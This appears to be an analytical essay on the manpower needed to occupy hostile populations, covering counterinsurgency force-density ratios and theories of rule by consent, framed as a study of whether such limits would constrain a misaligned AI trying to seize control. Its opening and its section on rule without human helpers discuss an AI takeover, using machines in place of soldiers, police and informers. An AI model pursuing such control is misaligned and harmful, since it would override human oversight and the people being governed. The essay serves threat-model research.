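# The manpower needed to occupy and control hostile populations, and whether it would limit a misaligned AI

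## What it takes to control an unwilling population

Military occupation is the temporary control of a territory by a foreign force that does not claim permanent sovereignty over it. It usually begins after one army has beaten another in a conventional war and has to deal with the inhabitants, some of whom may go on fighting. An insurgency is a protracted armed struggle by a non-state group against whoever governs, and counterinsurgency is the campaign to defeat it. *Overview*, the opening chapter of a US Army manual, describes insurgency as a contest for political power in which the rebels try to weaken the government's control and legitimacy while increasing their own control. Defeating an insurgency therefore takes more than soldiers. According to the Simons Center's *Joint publication on counterinsurgency updated*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff define counterinsurgency as a civilian and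 military effort that also addresses the insurgency's causes.

Conquerors have repeatedly won a war and then lacked enough people to control the population they defeated. This shortage limits rulers who need people to control other people. It might not limit a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If such a system tried to seize control from humanity, its goals might not depend on human work or consent, in which case it would have no population to govern. Or it might govern with machines in place of soldiers and police. Each possibility needs its own evidence. The human record comes first because it shows which tasks used up the manpower, and therefore what machines would have to do.

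### What the conqueror wants

How many people an occupier needs depends first on what it wants from the territory. *Boots on the Ground* (McGrath 2006), by a historian at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, shows how much this need changed during the American conquest of the Philippines. American troops took Manila from Spain in August 1898 and for the rest of that year held only an enclave around the city. Holding an enclave requires a defended perimeter and little contact with anyone outside it. In February 1899 war broke out with Emilio Aguinaldo's Filipino army, and the task became defeating an opposing force. By August the American commander, Elwell Otis, had about 30,000 men.

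Aguinaldo gave up conventional fighting at the end of 1899 and turned to guerrilla war. Otis then spread his troops across the archipelago, and American strength kept rising to a peak of 68,816 in October 1900, about ten months after the last conventional campaign. Otis had asked for many of these men while Aguinaldo still had an army in the field, so the peak does not measure the guerrilla war alone. Still, the Americans had more than twice as many soldiers in the islands to govern them as they had had in the middle of the conventional fighting.

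Extraction is harder to generalise about, because the manpower it takes depends heavily on what the conqueror extracts. An occupier who wants ore from one mine can fence the mine, guard the road to the port and ignore everyone else. An occupier who wants a share of every harvest has to know who farms what and send collectors to each village. Forced labour requires even closer contact, because workers can hide, run away or work badly, so someone has to watch them every day.

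Keeping order can take few people if the population has stopped resisting. In the American zone of Germany after 1945, the US Army created a constabulary with one constable for every 450 German civilians, or 2.2 per 1,000. Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which does research for the US military, judged this force entirely adequate for its limited objectives of maintaining public order, policing the black market and doing ordinary police work (*Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, 1995). The United Nations mission in Cambodia in the early 1990s had almost the same density, with about 20,000 troops and police for 9.1 million people. Quinlivan found that this mission by itself had no presence outside the large towns and no plausible means of coercing or protecting anybody. The Germans had surrendered, while Cambodia still had armed factions that the mission was supposed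 to disarm.

Governing and reshaping a society requires the most contact with its people. McGrath reproduces a US Army list of the tasks in such operations, which include running checkpoints and patrols, restoring civil authority, rebuilding infrastructure, equipping schools and hospitals, and reviving commerce. Most estimates of the manpower required leave much of this out. *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, lists economic development and institution-building as separate lines of effort in a counterinsurgency. Kneece and colleagues thought an analyst would ideally work out how much a given number of people could achieve in each line of effort. They did not do this for any of them, and based the size of the force essentially on protecting the population.

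The manpower needed depends on the occupier's methods as well as its aims. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, an essay in a military journal, finds that strategies centred on the population require a higher density of forces than strategies that target the enemy's fighters, because protecting and coercing civilians takes many people. It also reports that, contrary to conventional wisdom, armies fighting abroad need more people to coerce a population than to try to win it over.

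### The work that takes people

Quinlivan argued that the number of soldiers needed scales with the number of inhabitants rather than the number of rebels, because many of the soldiers must guard the population. Field troops pursue guerrillas, while static forces stay among the people, protect them from the insurgents, and cut off any food, money or information they might give the insurgents. Twice as many villages need about twice as many guards, even if the number of guerrillas stays the same. For this reason, Quinlivan thought the force devoted to order would almost certainly outnumber the force devoted to combat. He presented his cases as illustrations, not as proof of the rule.

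Guarding takes a lot of manpower. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one sentry post around the clock takes four people working 42 hours each, before anyone falls ill or goes on leave. The defenders must do this at every bridge, power station and police post they want to protect, while the insurgents need to gather at only one of them.

Patrolling requires additional troops, and it is hard to predict how terrain affects the number. Kneece and colleagues found no clear relationship between urbanisation and the force required. Soldiers can cordon off a city and control who enters, which helps them, but searching it house by house may take more troops than controlling the countryside. Quinlivan notes that foreign troops found it extremely difficult to patrol Somalia's squatter settlements, where flimsy shelters were packed together with no roads between them. Equipment also makes some difference.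 McGrath compared the police of five large American cities and found that departments with more vehicles had fewer officers per resident, although five cities are too small a sample to establish a rule.

The occupier then has to find the resisters, who look like everyone else. The US field manual on counterinsurgency, which Kneece and colleagues quote, distinguishes auxiliaries, whom reforms might win over, from fanatical fighters, whom the army will most likely have to kill or capture. To tell them apart, an occupier needs informants, interpreters, interrogators and clerks to keep the files. It also needs collaboration, meaning active help from local people, because few foreigners can tell who belongs in a village and who doesn't.

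Ordinary crime continues during an insurgency. The five police departments McGrath studied averaged 4.1 officers per 1,000 residents, and he concluded that an occupying force must set aside about that many of its members for police work. An occupier that inherits a working and loyal police force can leave much of this work to it. If the occupier disbands that force or finds it hostile, it must do the policing itself or tolerate the crime.

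An occupying force needs other people to supply its food, fuel, medical care, pay and orders. Quinlivan notes that the less the country itself can provide, the more logistics support the force needs. Most armies also replace their units after a fixed tour, a practice known as rotation, so they need a larger force at home than in the field. If an army keeps a fraction *f* of its units deployed on tours of length *T*, each unit has a break of *T*(1 − *f*)/*f* between tours. For six-month tours, the break is 24 months with a fifth of the army deployed and 12 months with a third deployed. Units must use that break to rest, travel, retrain for ordinary war and prepare for the next tour.

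Quinlivan used this arithmetic to show how quickly a large army runs out of troops. Holding a single city of one million people at a little over ten soldiers per 1,000 might have required the United States in 1995 to keep about a quarter of its regular infantry battalions there. Armies can ease the constraint by leaving soldiers in place instead of rotating them. In Malaya, where Britain fought a communist insurgency from 1948 to 1960, most British battalions rotated out after one to three years, but McGrath records that the Malay battalions and the Gurkhas, soldiers Britain recruited in Nepal, stayed for nearly the whole conflict.

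### Measuring the manpower

The term "security forces" covers foreign and local soldiers, paramilitaries and police. There are two ways to measure their number relative to the task. The older, the tie-down ratio, is the number of security forces per insurgent. The other, force density, is the number per 1,000 inhabitants, and the well-known rule of thumb that an occupier needs 20 per 1,000 refers to this measure. Force density can be calculated using the population of the whole country or only that of the area of operations, the part of the country where the campaign is fought.

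A hypothetical example shows how the measures differ. A country of 10 million people faces an insurgency of 5,000 fighters in its northern region, where 4 million people live. The occupier has 40,000 foreign soldiers there, including 15,000 who work in supply, medicine and headquarters. Another 40,000 local soldiers and police serve alongside them. For simplicity, the occupier has no foreign or local forces elsewhere in the country.

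| Who counts | Number | Per 1,000 in the whole country | Per 1,000 in the area of operations | Per insurgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All security forces | 80,000 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| Foreign soldiers only | 40,000 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Foreign soldiers without support troops | 25,000 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 5 |

All the figures in the table describe the same force on the same day, so an advocate of the occupation could correctly calculate a ratio of 20 per 1,000 and a critic 2.5. The table also leaves out rotation. If the foreign soldiers serve six-month tours with two years between them, the occupier needs an army of 200,000 to keep 40,000 in place.

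If an intelligence officer revises the estimate of insurgents from 5,000 to 10,000, all the tie-down ratios halve even though the occupier's forces haven't changed, while the densities stay the same. This is one reason analysts moved away from tie-down ratios. Moore (2013), in *Counterinsurgency force ratio*, says analysts tend to base ratios on population because they can't know precisely how many insurgents there are, and Kneece and colleagues call past estimates of insurgent strength notoriously poor even for wars that are over. Some also object to tie-down ratios in principle. Richard Clutterbuck, writing about Malaya in 1966, dismissed the claim that each guerrilla ties down ten or twelve government troops as "a dangerous illusion", and Quinlivan cites him to support his own view that the size of the guerrilla force has little to do with the number of soldiers required. The U.S. Army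 also came to prefer density, which it defines to include the host country's soldiers and police.

The largest weakness of density as a measure is that it depends on whom one counts, as Malaya shows. For the early 1950s, Quinlivan gives close to 40,000 regular troops, 29,800 regular police and 41,300 special constables, in a population of about 5.5 million. The troops alone come to about 7 per 1,000 residents. Adding the regular police raises the density to nearly 13, and adding the special constables raises it to 20, the figure Quinlivan reports. Including Britain's Home Guard of 210,000, not all of whom were armed or active at any one time, would raise it to about 58.

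McGrath disputes the first of these figures, since most sources put the troops nearer to 30,000. He also objects that Quinlivan counts local forces in some cases but not in others. Like Quinlivan, he thinks they should be counted, although the British authorities of the time insisted that police were no substitute for soldiers. Across the operations McGrath studied, mostly occupations and peacekeeping missions, foreign forces averaged 10.76 per 1,000, and the average rose to 13.26 when he added local forces that were fit for duty. To add them, he had to assume that a soldier, a contractor and a local policeman are equally useful, which a commander on the spot might well dispute.

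Even peaceful places need police. Quinlivan reports that the United States had 2.3 sworn police officers per 1,000 people in the early 1990s, or 3.1 counting police departments' civilian employees.

Estimates of force density can depend as much on which people are counted as on which forces are. Britain kept around 32,000 soldiers and police in Northern Ireland for a population of just over 1.6 million, which Quinlivan puts at about 20 per 1,000 residents. Kneece and colleagues left out the Protestant majority, reasoning that insurgents had effectively no influence among them. Excluding more than half the population more than doubles the density. They also excluded the Malays in Malaya and, in Iraq, the roughly 3 million inhabitants of three Kurdish provinces that had seen almost no violence.

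There is a good case for the adjustment, since a district without resistance does not need many soldiers. But it requires a judgement about where the conflict is, and planners have to guess this without an analyst's later knowledge of where fighting broke out. For future operations, Kneece and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on fairly cursory research into where an insurgency might arise, and that they used the whole country where no area stood out.

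The ratio also depends on when the troops are counted. McGrath and Kneece et al. both use each force's peak strength. For the Philippines, which had about seven million people, McGrath's peak gives 9.8 American soldiers per 1,000 residents. The 30,000 men there in August 1899 were about 4 per 1,000, and the roughly 23,000 who remained by 1903, after the main insurrection had ended, were about 3 per 1,000.

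## Theories of why rulers depend on obedience

Even with 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, the security forces are outnumbered fifty to one. An occupation at that density lasts only while most people comply, whether from fear, interest, habit or belief. Writers since the sixteenth century have argued that every ruler depends on compliance in this way, and some concluded that subjects can bring down any ruler by refusing to obey.

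The argument that rulers depend on obedience contains two claims with different consequences for manpower. The first is that rulers depend on the mass of their subjects, whose work and taxes keep the state going, and the second is that they depend on the soldiers, police and officials who carry out their orders. A ruler who depends only on the second group can ignore what most people want as long as that much smaller group stays loyal.

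### Dependence on subjects

Étienne de La Boétie, a French student, wrote an early and influential version of the argument around 1550. He began his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (La Boétie 1942, translated by Harry Kurz) by asking why a million people may obey one man who is often weaker and more cowardly than they are. He reasoned that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and that his subjects supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. He argued that they do not need to attack the tyrant, because he falls once they stop supporting him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," La Boétie wrote.

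La Boétie's main explanation for why people so rarely do this was custom. The first generation submits to force, while later generations obey willingly because they have known nothing else. He added that rulers also distract their subjects. He retold an old story about Cyrus of Persia, who faced a rebellion in the conquered Lydian city of Sardis and wanted neither to sack the city nor to keep an army there to police it. Cyrus opened brothels, taverns and public games, and never again had to use force against the Lydians. The story isn't evidence that distraction works, but the problem Cyrus faces is a shortage of manpower.

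La Boétie did not reproach conquered peoples for obeying. When the fortune of war forces a nation to serve, he wrote, nobody should be amazed that it obeys. He promised instant freedom to people oppressed by one of their own, not by "alien foes". His promise therefore gives little guidance on the first years of an occupation, before people obey out of habit rather than because they are forced to.

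The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a theory of political action. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp 1990), he lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority (the subjects' belief that the ruler has a right to command); the number of people who obey and help; their skills and knowledge; habits and shared beliefs that favour obedience; material resources; and sanctions (punishments). He argues that rulers get all six from other people, who can withhold them.

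Sharp described how a ruler can lose power. People who no longer accept the ruler's authority cooperate less, so the ruler has to rely more on punishment. That takes more police and officials, just when fewer people are willing to serve. Punishment also works only on people who fear it enough to resume cooperating, and if enough people keep refusing, the economy or the administration stops. Sharp added that rulers need more help as their control becomes more extensive and detailed. By this reasoning, collecting a share of every harvest would take more help than fencing off a mine.

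Sharp thought that subjects could withdraw their cooperation only under certain conditions. They have to refuse together, since a ruler can deal with isolated people one by one. To do so, they need bodies that can act independently of the state, such as religious groups, villages or political parties. Where a ruler has destroyed or taken over these bodies, Sharp expected the ruler's power to go largely unchecked. Subjects also need enough skill and discipline to keep refusing under repression.

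*The Politics of Gene Sharp* (Martin, 2013) reports that activists took up Sharp's ideas enthusiastically while few academics paid them much attention. Brian Martin was an exception, and his 1989 review essay remains useful because he sympathised with Sharp's aims. He objected that simply dividing people into rulers and subjects leaves out the institutions that make refusal difficult. Workers could in principle walk out on an oppressive ruler, but differences of status, wages, gender and ethnicity divide them, and many benefit from the system that exploits them. In a bureaucracy nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates, so it is hard to say who rules whom.

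Martin also pointed to technology, since a community that can feed and shelter itself without massive outside help is better able to defy an aggressor. He accepted that Sharp could fit such factors into his six sources, but only as an afterthought. Even so, he considered Sharp's theory far more useful to activists than theories of social structure, and thought it worked best against an obvious oppressor, which a foreign army usually is.

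But a foreign army also brings much of its power with it. Sharp acknowledged that an occupation regime's administrators and enforcers largely have their base outside the country, although he thought the process of withdrawing cooperation still generally applied. Inhabitants can withhold only what the occupier takes from them. A general strike defeats the purpose of an occupier that wants their labour, but they have almost nothing to refuse one that wants land with nobody on it or ore that its own miners dig.

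### Dependence on agents

The Scottish philosopher David Hume distinguished more clearly between a ruler's dependence on his subjects and his dependence on his guards. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so governors have only opinion to support them. He applied this even to military despotisms, but conceded that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts" against their inclination. Such a ruler still had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". So a despot can do without the good opinion of most subjects, as long as he keeps that of the people with weapons.

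Hume used "opinion" to mean the beliefs that the government is generally beneficial, that the rulers have a right to power, and that people have a right to their property. He argued that fear and self-interest can strengthen a ruler's authority but cannot create it. A single man's bodily force "can reach but a small way", so a tyrant can frighten people only if others will act for him, and nobody expects a reward from a ruler who has no authority yet.

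He wrote that a tyrant's further power rests on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others", which makes the requirement weaker than it first appears. A guard may obey because he expects the other guards to punish him if he doesn't, and each of them may obey for the same reason. The tyrant can then survive even if no guard believes in his right to rule, but his position depends on the guards' expectations of one another, which can change suddenly.

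Hannah Arendt, a German-born American political theorist, built the same dependence into her definitions. *On Violence* (Arendt 1969) defines power as the ability of a group to act in concert, whereas violence relies on implements and can, up to a point, work without large numbers of people. Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, yet revolutions have succeeded. Arendt argued that this superiority lasts only as long as soldiers and police are prepared to use their weapons. She noted that in the Hungarian revolution of 1956 the arms changed hands within a few hours. She applied the point to slavery too, arguing that the masters' organised solidarity kept down slaves who always outnumbered their master.

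None of these writers worked out how many agents a ruler needs. Arendt thought a tyrant's helpers might be rather few. Using illustrative numbers, La Boétie described a chain in which five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them and six thousand under the six hundred, until perhaps millions have some stake in the tyranny. The chain shows why it is easy to treat a ruler's dependence on agents and dependence on subjects as one. Under a home-grown tyrant, most agents are also subjects, with families and neighbours among the people they police, so public discontent can spread to them.

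Foreign soldiers have fewer such ties. La Boétie, citing the Greek historian Xenophon, observed that bad kings hired foreigners because they were afraid to arm the people they had wronged. An occupier starts with the advantage of foreign soldiers but without local agents. Arendt expected a foreign conqueror to dominate easily only where the defeated government was powerless and the nation unused to exercising political power. Elsewhere, she thought, the invader would immediately seek a local base of support by setting up a government of collaborators.

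Arendt and Sharp disagreed about what happens when unarmed people refuse to obey. Arendt thought that if Gandhi had faced Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany instead of England, the outcome would have been "massacre and submission". Sharp expected repression to backfire in many cases, because brutality against peaceful people can disturb the ruler's own troops and supporters. He called this political jiu-jitsu. Who is right depends largely on whether enforcers will keep obeying when ordered to shoot people who are not fighting back. That probably varies between armies and can't be settled by deduction, but records of resistance under occupation provide some evidence.

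### Why people may obey a ruler they all oppose

The case for refusal assumes that people who want a ruler gone can act on that wish. The economist Timur Kuran explained the main difficulty in "Now Out of Never", his 1991 article on the East European revolutions of 1989. He distinguished what people privately want from what they show in public. Someone who opposes the regime may still attend its parades, because open opposition is dangerous when few others join in. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must openly oppose the regime before they will too.

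La Boétie had noticed part of this, writing that lovers of liberty remain ineffective under a tyrant because "they are not known to one another". Kuran added that hidden preferences make revolts hard to foresee. Neither the regime nor its opponents know the thresholds at which people would join a revolt, so a government can look secure until shortly before it falls.

A hypothetical town of 1,000 people illustrates the mechanism. The ruler has ten police officers there, each of whom can arrest and beat one protester a day, so a protester's chance of arrest is one in two if 20 people protest and one in four if 40 do. People judge the danger from the size of the previous day's crowd, and arrested protesters return the next day. Twenty people will protest whatever the risk. Another 20 will accept a risk of up to one in two, 40 up to one in four, 80 up to one in eight, 160 up to one in 16, and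 320 up to one in 32. The other 360 never protest.

| Day | Protesters | Each protester's chance of arrest | People who join the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 in 2 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 1 in 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 80 | 1 in 8 | 80 |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 320 | 1 in 32 | 320 |
| 6 | 640 | 1 in 64 | 0 |

If one of the first 20 people is slightly more cautious and will accept at most a one-in-two risk of arrest, only 19 people protest on the first day. Their chance of arrest is ten in 19, or about 53 per cent, which is too high for anyone else to join, so the crowd stays at 19. Only one person's caution has changed, and the town's grievances are the same, but 621 of the people who would have marched on the sixth day stay at home. An observer counting protesters would conclude that the ruler had little opposition.

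An eleventh officer would have had the same effect on the original town by raising the first day's risk to 55 per cent. But once 640 people are in the street, the ruler would need more than 320 officers to make the risk that high. A small force can therefore control a population that has not begun to protest and be useless against it a week later.

The example is so sensitive because each group is only just large enough to bring out the next, and a real population may not be so finely balanced. If the second group had 30 people instead of 20, losing one person from the first would still stop the protest on the first day. The protest would survive that loss if several people in the second group would accept a risk of three in five.

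The same reasoning applies to the ruler's agents. A soldier who refuses an order alone goes to a military prison, but if most of his unit refuses, there may be nobody willing to arrest them. Revolts and mutinies can reinforce each other, since a larger crowd makes the soldiers' orders more unpleasant to carry out, and soldiers who hesitate make the crowd safer.

### How small a coalition can be

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow gave a different reason to question whether rulers depend on the mass of their subjects. They divided a country's residents by their role in keeping the leader in office. The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In a democracy the coalition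 may be close to half the voters, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers and officials.

A ruler with a small coalition can buy its loyalty cheaply. If a ruler has 100 million dollars a year to spend on supporters, a coalition of 1,000 people can receive 100,000 dollars each, but a coalition of a million can receive only 100 dollars each. Private rewards therefore work better with a small coalition, while a ruler with a large one does better to spend the money on things that benefit everyone, such as roads or security.

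Supporters' loyalty also depends on the size of the selectorate. A supporter who deserts the leader for a challenger may not get a place in the challenger's coalition once the challenger is secure. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of a place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If the challenger needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of a million, the chance is one in 1,000. If the challenger needs half a million, it is one in two. Members of a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate therefore have strong reasons to stay loyal, even to a leader they dislike.

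This is a serious objection to the idea that a ruler who governs badly must eventually lose power. Most of the population can be miserable without endangering the leader, and spending on their welfare may endanger the leader more because it leaves less for the coalition. La Boétie would have recognised the arrangement, but he thought the favourites were fools because tyrants so often ruined or killed them. The four political scientists can reply that a favourite may know the danger and still do worse by changing sides.

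But a winning coalition contains the people whose desertion would bring the leader down, such as the generals. It leaves out most of the soldiers who obey them, and a thousand loyal supporters cannot patrol a country of ten million by themselves. Selectorate theory helps explain who must be rewarded, but the number of agents a ruler needs depends on what the ruler wants done and how much people resist. A foreign conqueror might buy the support of a small local coalition cheaply and still need a large force to protect it.

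### Rule without human helpers

Arendt wrote that no government has ever relied exclusively on the means of violence, since even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they would eliminate "the human factor completely" and conceivably allow one man with a push button to destroy anyone he pleased.

Arendt's text quotes a forecast, from a 1968 collection on future weapons, that robot soldiers would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years. She also quoted it in *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt 1969), an essay version published that February. The forecast was far too early, but her reasoning does not depend on its date. Governments with better tanks and rifles still needed soldiers to use them. A machine that needs no willing operator removes the soldiers' chance to refuse.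 It also undermines Hume's premise that force is always on the side of the governed, which held because rulers could get force only from people.

Arendt wrote in *On Violence* that robot soldiers could destroy whomever their owner pleased, but she did not claim that they could govern. She held that a gun can produce instant and perfect obedience but never power, by which she meant people acting together. Whether that matters to a ruler depends on the ruler's aim. Obedience at gunpoint may be enough to clear land or keep people away from a mine. It is less clearly enough to run a hospital, where an unwilling doctor can do harm that a guard would not notice.

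Arendt thought that terror works only when people are isolated from one another, and that a ruler keeps them isolated by making every neighbour a possible informer. Robot soldiers alone would not replace those informers. An owner who wanted that kind of control would also need machines that could watch people and understand what they were doing. In Arendt's example of robot soldiers, one man still controls them by pushing a button. Her theory was not meant to answer whether AI could take over the work of soldiers and officials, with or without such a man.

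### What theory alone cannot settle

Consent theories are difficult to test against history because they can fit any outcome. A regime's survival can be taken as proof that its subjects cooperated, and its fall as proof that they stopped. A better test would measure people's willingness to obey before the outcome is known. That is hard to do because, as Kuran argues, people living under a dangerous ruler have good reason to hide how willing they are.

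Hume's and Arendt's arguments imply that human rulers need some willing agents, but not whether controlling a hostile population takes two agents per 1,000 inhabitants or fifty. The number may also vary widely between populations that look alike, because small differences in individual willingness can determine whether a country stays quiet or revolts, as they do in the hypothetical town. Military planners still have to choose a figure before they send troops, and they have usually taken it from past operations.

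## Planning ratios drawn from past operations

The ratio planners most often take from past operations is 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, usually attributed to Quinlivan's 1995 article. Woodford (2016), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, writes that Quinlivan looked at 13 historical cases and concluded that success required this density. *Counterinsurgency Force Ratios*, a US Army monograph, credits him with research pointing to an optimum ratio. Quinlivan drew neither conclusion in the 1995 article, but he stated the requirement firmly in a 2003 essay about Iraq.

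### The 1995 cases

Quinlivan calculated the force density of operations in which soldiers or police had tried to keep order. He sorted the results into three bands: one to four per 1,000 inhabitants, four to ten, and more than ten.

| Operation | Security forces | Population | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations in Cambodia, early 1990s | about 20,000 | 9.1 million | 2.2 |
| India in Punjab, early 1990s | 115,000 | 20.2 million | 5.7 |
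| United States in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 6.6 |
| Britain in Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 5.5 million | about 20 |
| Britain in Northern Ireland | 32,000 | 1.6 million | about 20 |

In Punjab, Indian forces fought Sikh militants who had some popular support. Human rights groups accused the Indian forces of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, and Quinlivan observed that even such a harsh campaign had required large forces. In the Dominican Republic, American soldiers and Marines landed to prevent a civil war and took responsibility for order in much of the country.

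The densities don't all count the same kinds of forces. The Punjab figure covers soldiers, paramilitaries and police, while the Dominican figure covers only Americans. The Cambodian figure leaves out about 60,000 local police whom the United Nations supervised. Adding them would raise the density from 2.2 to nearly 9 and move Cambodia into the middle band.

Quinlivan called the cases behind these numbers "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that the forces' results did not always amount to success. He thought an intervening power needed enough troops but could still fail with them. He did not set 20 per 1,000 as a minimum, and he used a little over ten per 1,000 for his city of one million.

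Quinlivan's main conclusion was that many countries were too populous for outsiders to plausibly stabilise. When the United States intervened in a country before the Second World War, a small landing force of Marines and sailors could often secure its port. By 1993 Havana had 2.2 million people and Bogotá had 5 million. At ten troops per 1,000 residents, Bogotá alone would require 50,000, so an intervening army could not avoid the problem by starting with the capital and working outwards.

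### How the figure became a rule

Quinlivan returned to the subject in "Burden of Victory", an essay in the summer 2003 issue of *RAND Review*. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency*, he now treated 20 per 1,000 as a requirement and calculated that Iraq, with 25 million people, would need 500,000 foreign troops.

McGrath also noticed that Quinlivan counted only foreign troops when he discussed Iraq in his 2003 essay, although his figure of 20 per 1,000 residents for Malaya had included local police. If only foreign troops counted, Britain's successful campaign in Malaya, with about 7 soldiers per 1,000, would have had only about a third of the troops it needed.

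Commentators soon described the figure as older than the evidence supports. StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (October 2003), a short commentary on a military news site, called 20 per 1,000 the "long time rule of thumb". It also listed exceptions, including African peacekeeping missions, which had often succeeded with five or fewer per 1,000. An older rule did exist, but it compared the number of soldiers with the number of insurgents. Woodford reports that Sir Robert Thompson, who served on the British staff in Malaya, later said a journalist had invented it.

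The US Army had no comparable figure of its own. From 1941 it published a manual of planning factors that helped staff officers estimate things like casualties and replacements. McGrath found nothing in it about how large a force an occupation needs, because planners using it worked within a troop strength their superiors had already set. The Army discarded the manual in the 1990s.

In December 2006, as the insurgency in Iraq was growing worse, the U.S. Army and Marine Corps issued a new counterinsurgency manual, FM 3-24. FM 3-24 preferred force density, the number of counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents, to tie-down ratios, which compare counterinsurgents with insurgents. It said that most recommended densities were 20 to 25 and that 20 was often considered the minimum, though any such number depended heavily on the situation.

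The manual's source notes show where this came from. Glenn Kozelka, an Army major, traced the paragraph to the opening of McGrath's book in a 2009 monograph on the ratios, also called *Boots on the Ground*. In that opening, McGrath was summarising other people's recommendations, drawing on Quinlivan and press articles. He went on to argue that 20 was too high, but the manual used that figure and left out his own. The ratio's appearances in RAND's magazine, McGrath's book and the Army manual all go back largely to Quinlivan's list, so they are not three independent confirmations of it.

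FM 3-24 counted local forces, as Quinlivan had in 1995, but *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* points out that the manual used the population of the area of operations instead of the whole country's. For the hypothetical country of 10 million with an insurgency in its northern region, this cuts the requirement from 200,000 security personnel to 80,000. The manual kept the ratio of 20 per 1,000 residents, although the densities behind it came from whole populations.

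Later manuals dropped the rule. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 manual kept density as a measure but left out the number. In it, the Joint Chiefs also advised commanders who could not reach the necessary density to consider limited objectives or a longer campaign. The 2013 joint manual and the Army's 2014 revision contain neither a ratio nor any discussion of density. The Dupuy Institute thinks this is probably because researchers had by then tested the relationship more carefully.

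### Lower figures from other cases

To replace the rule with an average, McGrath chose seven operations he considered successful: the Philippines from 1899, the occupations of Germany, Austria and Japan after 1945, Malaya, Bosnia and Kosovo. Foreign forces ranged from 4.9 per 1,000 inhabitants in Japan to 21.1 in Kosovo, and only Kosovo came close to 20. With local forces included, the average was 13.26, which he proposed as a basic planning figure. He found that most variation fell between about 7 and 25.

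An average of such different operations gives a planner little guidance for any one of them, as the foreword to McGrath's study points out. McGrath also warned against relying on small deployments. Kosovo is so small that the US Army could help to reach a high troop density there by sending roughly a brigade, a few thousand soldiers. A government can easily send more troops than it needs to such a small place, and the recorded ratio then includes the surplus as if it had been required.

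Even the population can be uncertain. Bosnia's last census before its war, in 1991, counted 4.4 million people, and the war then killed or displaced a large part of them. McGrath used 4 million, while Quinlivan used 2.6 million in his 2003 essay. Kozelka's own estimate of 2.75 million gives a density of 21.8 troops per 1,000 people, which implies a force of about 60,000. That force comes to 15 per 1,000 with McGrath's population and 23 with Quinlivan's, so whether Bosnia supports the rule depends on how many people had fled.

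A larger RAND study, *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003), compared Germany, Japan, Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan, and applied the lessons to Iraq. It uses "nation-building" to include political and economic reconstruction as well as keeping order. McGrath reports that the study recommended no particular troop density, but found fewer casualties on both sides where density was higher. He took this to mean that more troops lead to less resistance. Causation could also run the other way, since governments find it easier to keep a large force in a country where few of its troops are being killed.

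In a second RAND study, published in 2005, Seth Jones and colleagues did set a minimum. According to Kozelka, they compared Iraq, Afghanistan and Kosovo with six other operations and concluded that success takes at least 10 soldiers, 1.5 international police and 2 local police per 1,000 inhabitants, or 13.5 in all. John Brown, a retired general and former head of the Army's history office, found an average of 10 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants across a list of American occupations. Kozelka noted that the list left out Iraq and the American West.

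The studies behind the 13.26 and 13.5 figures share several cases, including Bosnia and Kosovo, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Kozelka thought all the ratios were too low for counterinsurgency because the studies mixed wars with peacekeeping missions that faced little violence. By his count, McGrath included five peace operations for every two irregular wars. Kozelka preferred a ratio of 20, based on Malaya and Iraq, which he called successful.

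Kozelka's own monograph contains the best counterexample. In 1969 the United States and its allies had about 1.1 million men in South Vietnam, a country of about 16 million. That is 69 per 1,000, and they still lost. He points out that they were also fighting a conventional war, so many of those men were not there to guard villages. Even so, the case shows that reaching the ratio does not guarantee success.

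### From a ratio to an army

To get from a density to the size of an army, a planner has to add rotation, and the arithmetic follows from the cycle that each unit goes through. Suppose every unit alternates between a tour of length *T* and a break of length *B*, and the army staggers the tours so that the same number of units is always away. Each unit then spends *T* out of every *T* + *B* months deployed, so the share of the army deployed at any moment is

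*f* = *T* / (*T* + *B*).

Solving for the break gives

*B* = *T* (1/*f* − 1).

For six-month tours, this gives the breaks already mentioned, 24 months with a fifth of the army deployed and 12 with a third. For four-month tours, it gives 16 and 8 months. All four values match Quinlivan's. The calculation also fits his example of a city of one million. If a quarter of the infantry is always there on six-month tours, soldiers get 18 months between tours and the full cycle takes 24 months. Quinlivan likewise wrote that every infantry soldier would have served there within two years.

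If *D* people must be in the field, the units in rotation need *D*/*f* people. The army as a whole must be larger still, because some soldiers work in schools, headquarters and other posts that never deploy. Quinlivan noted that the share of personnel deployed is therefore smaller than the share of units deployed.

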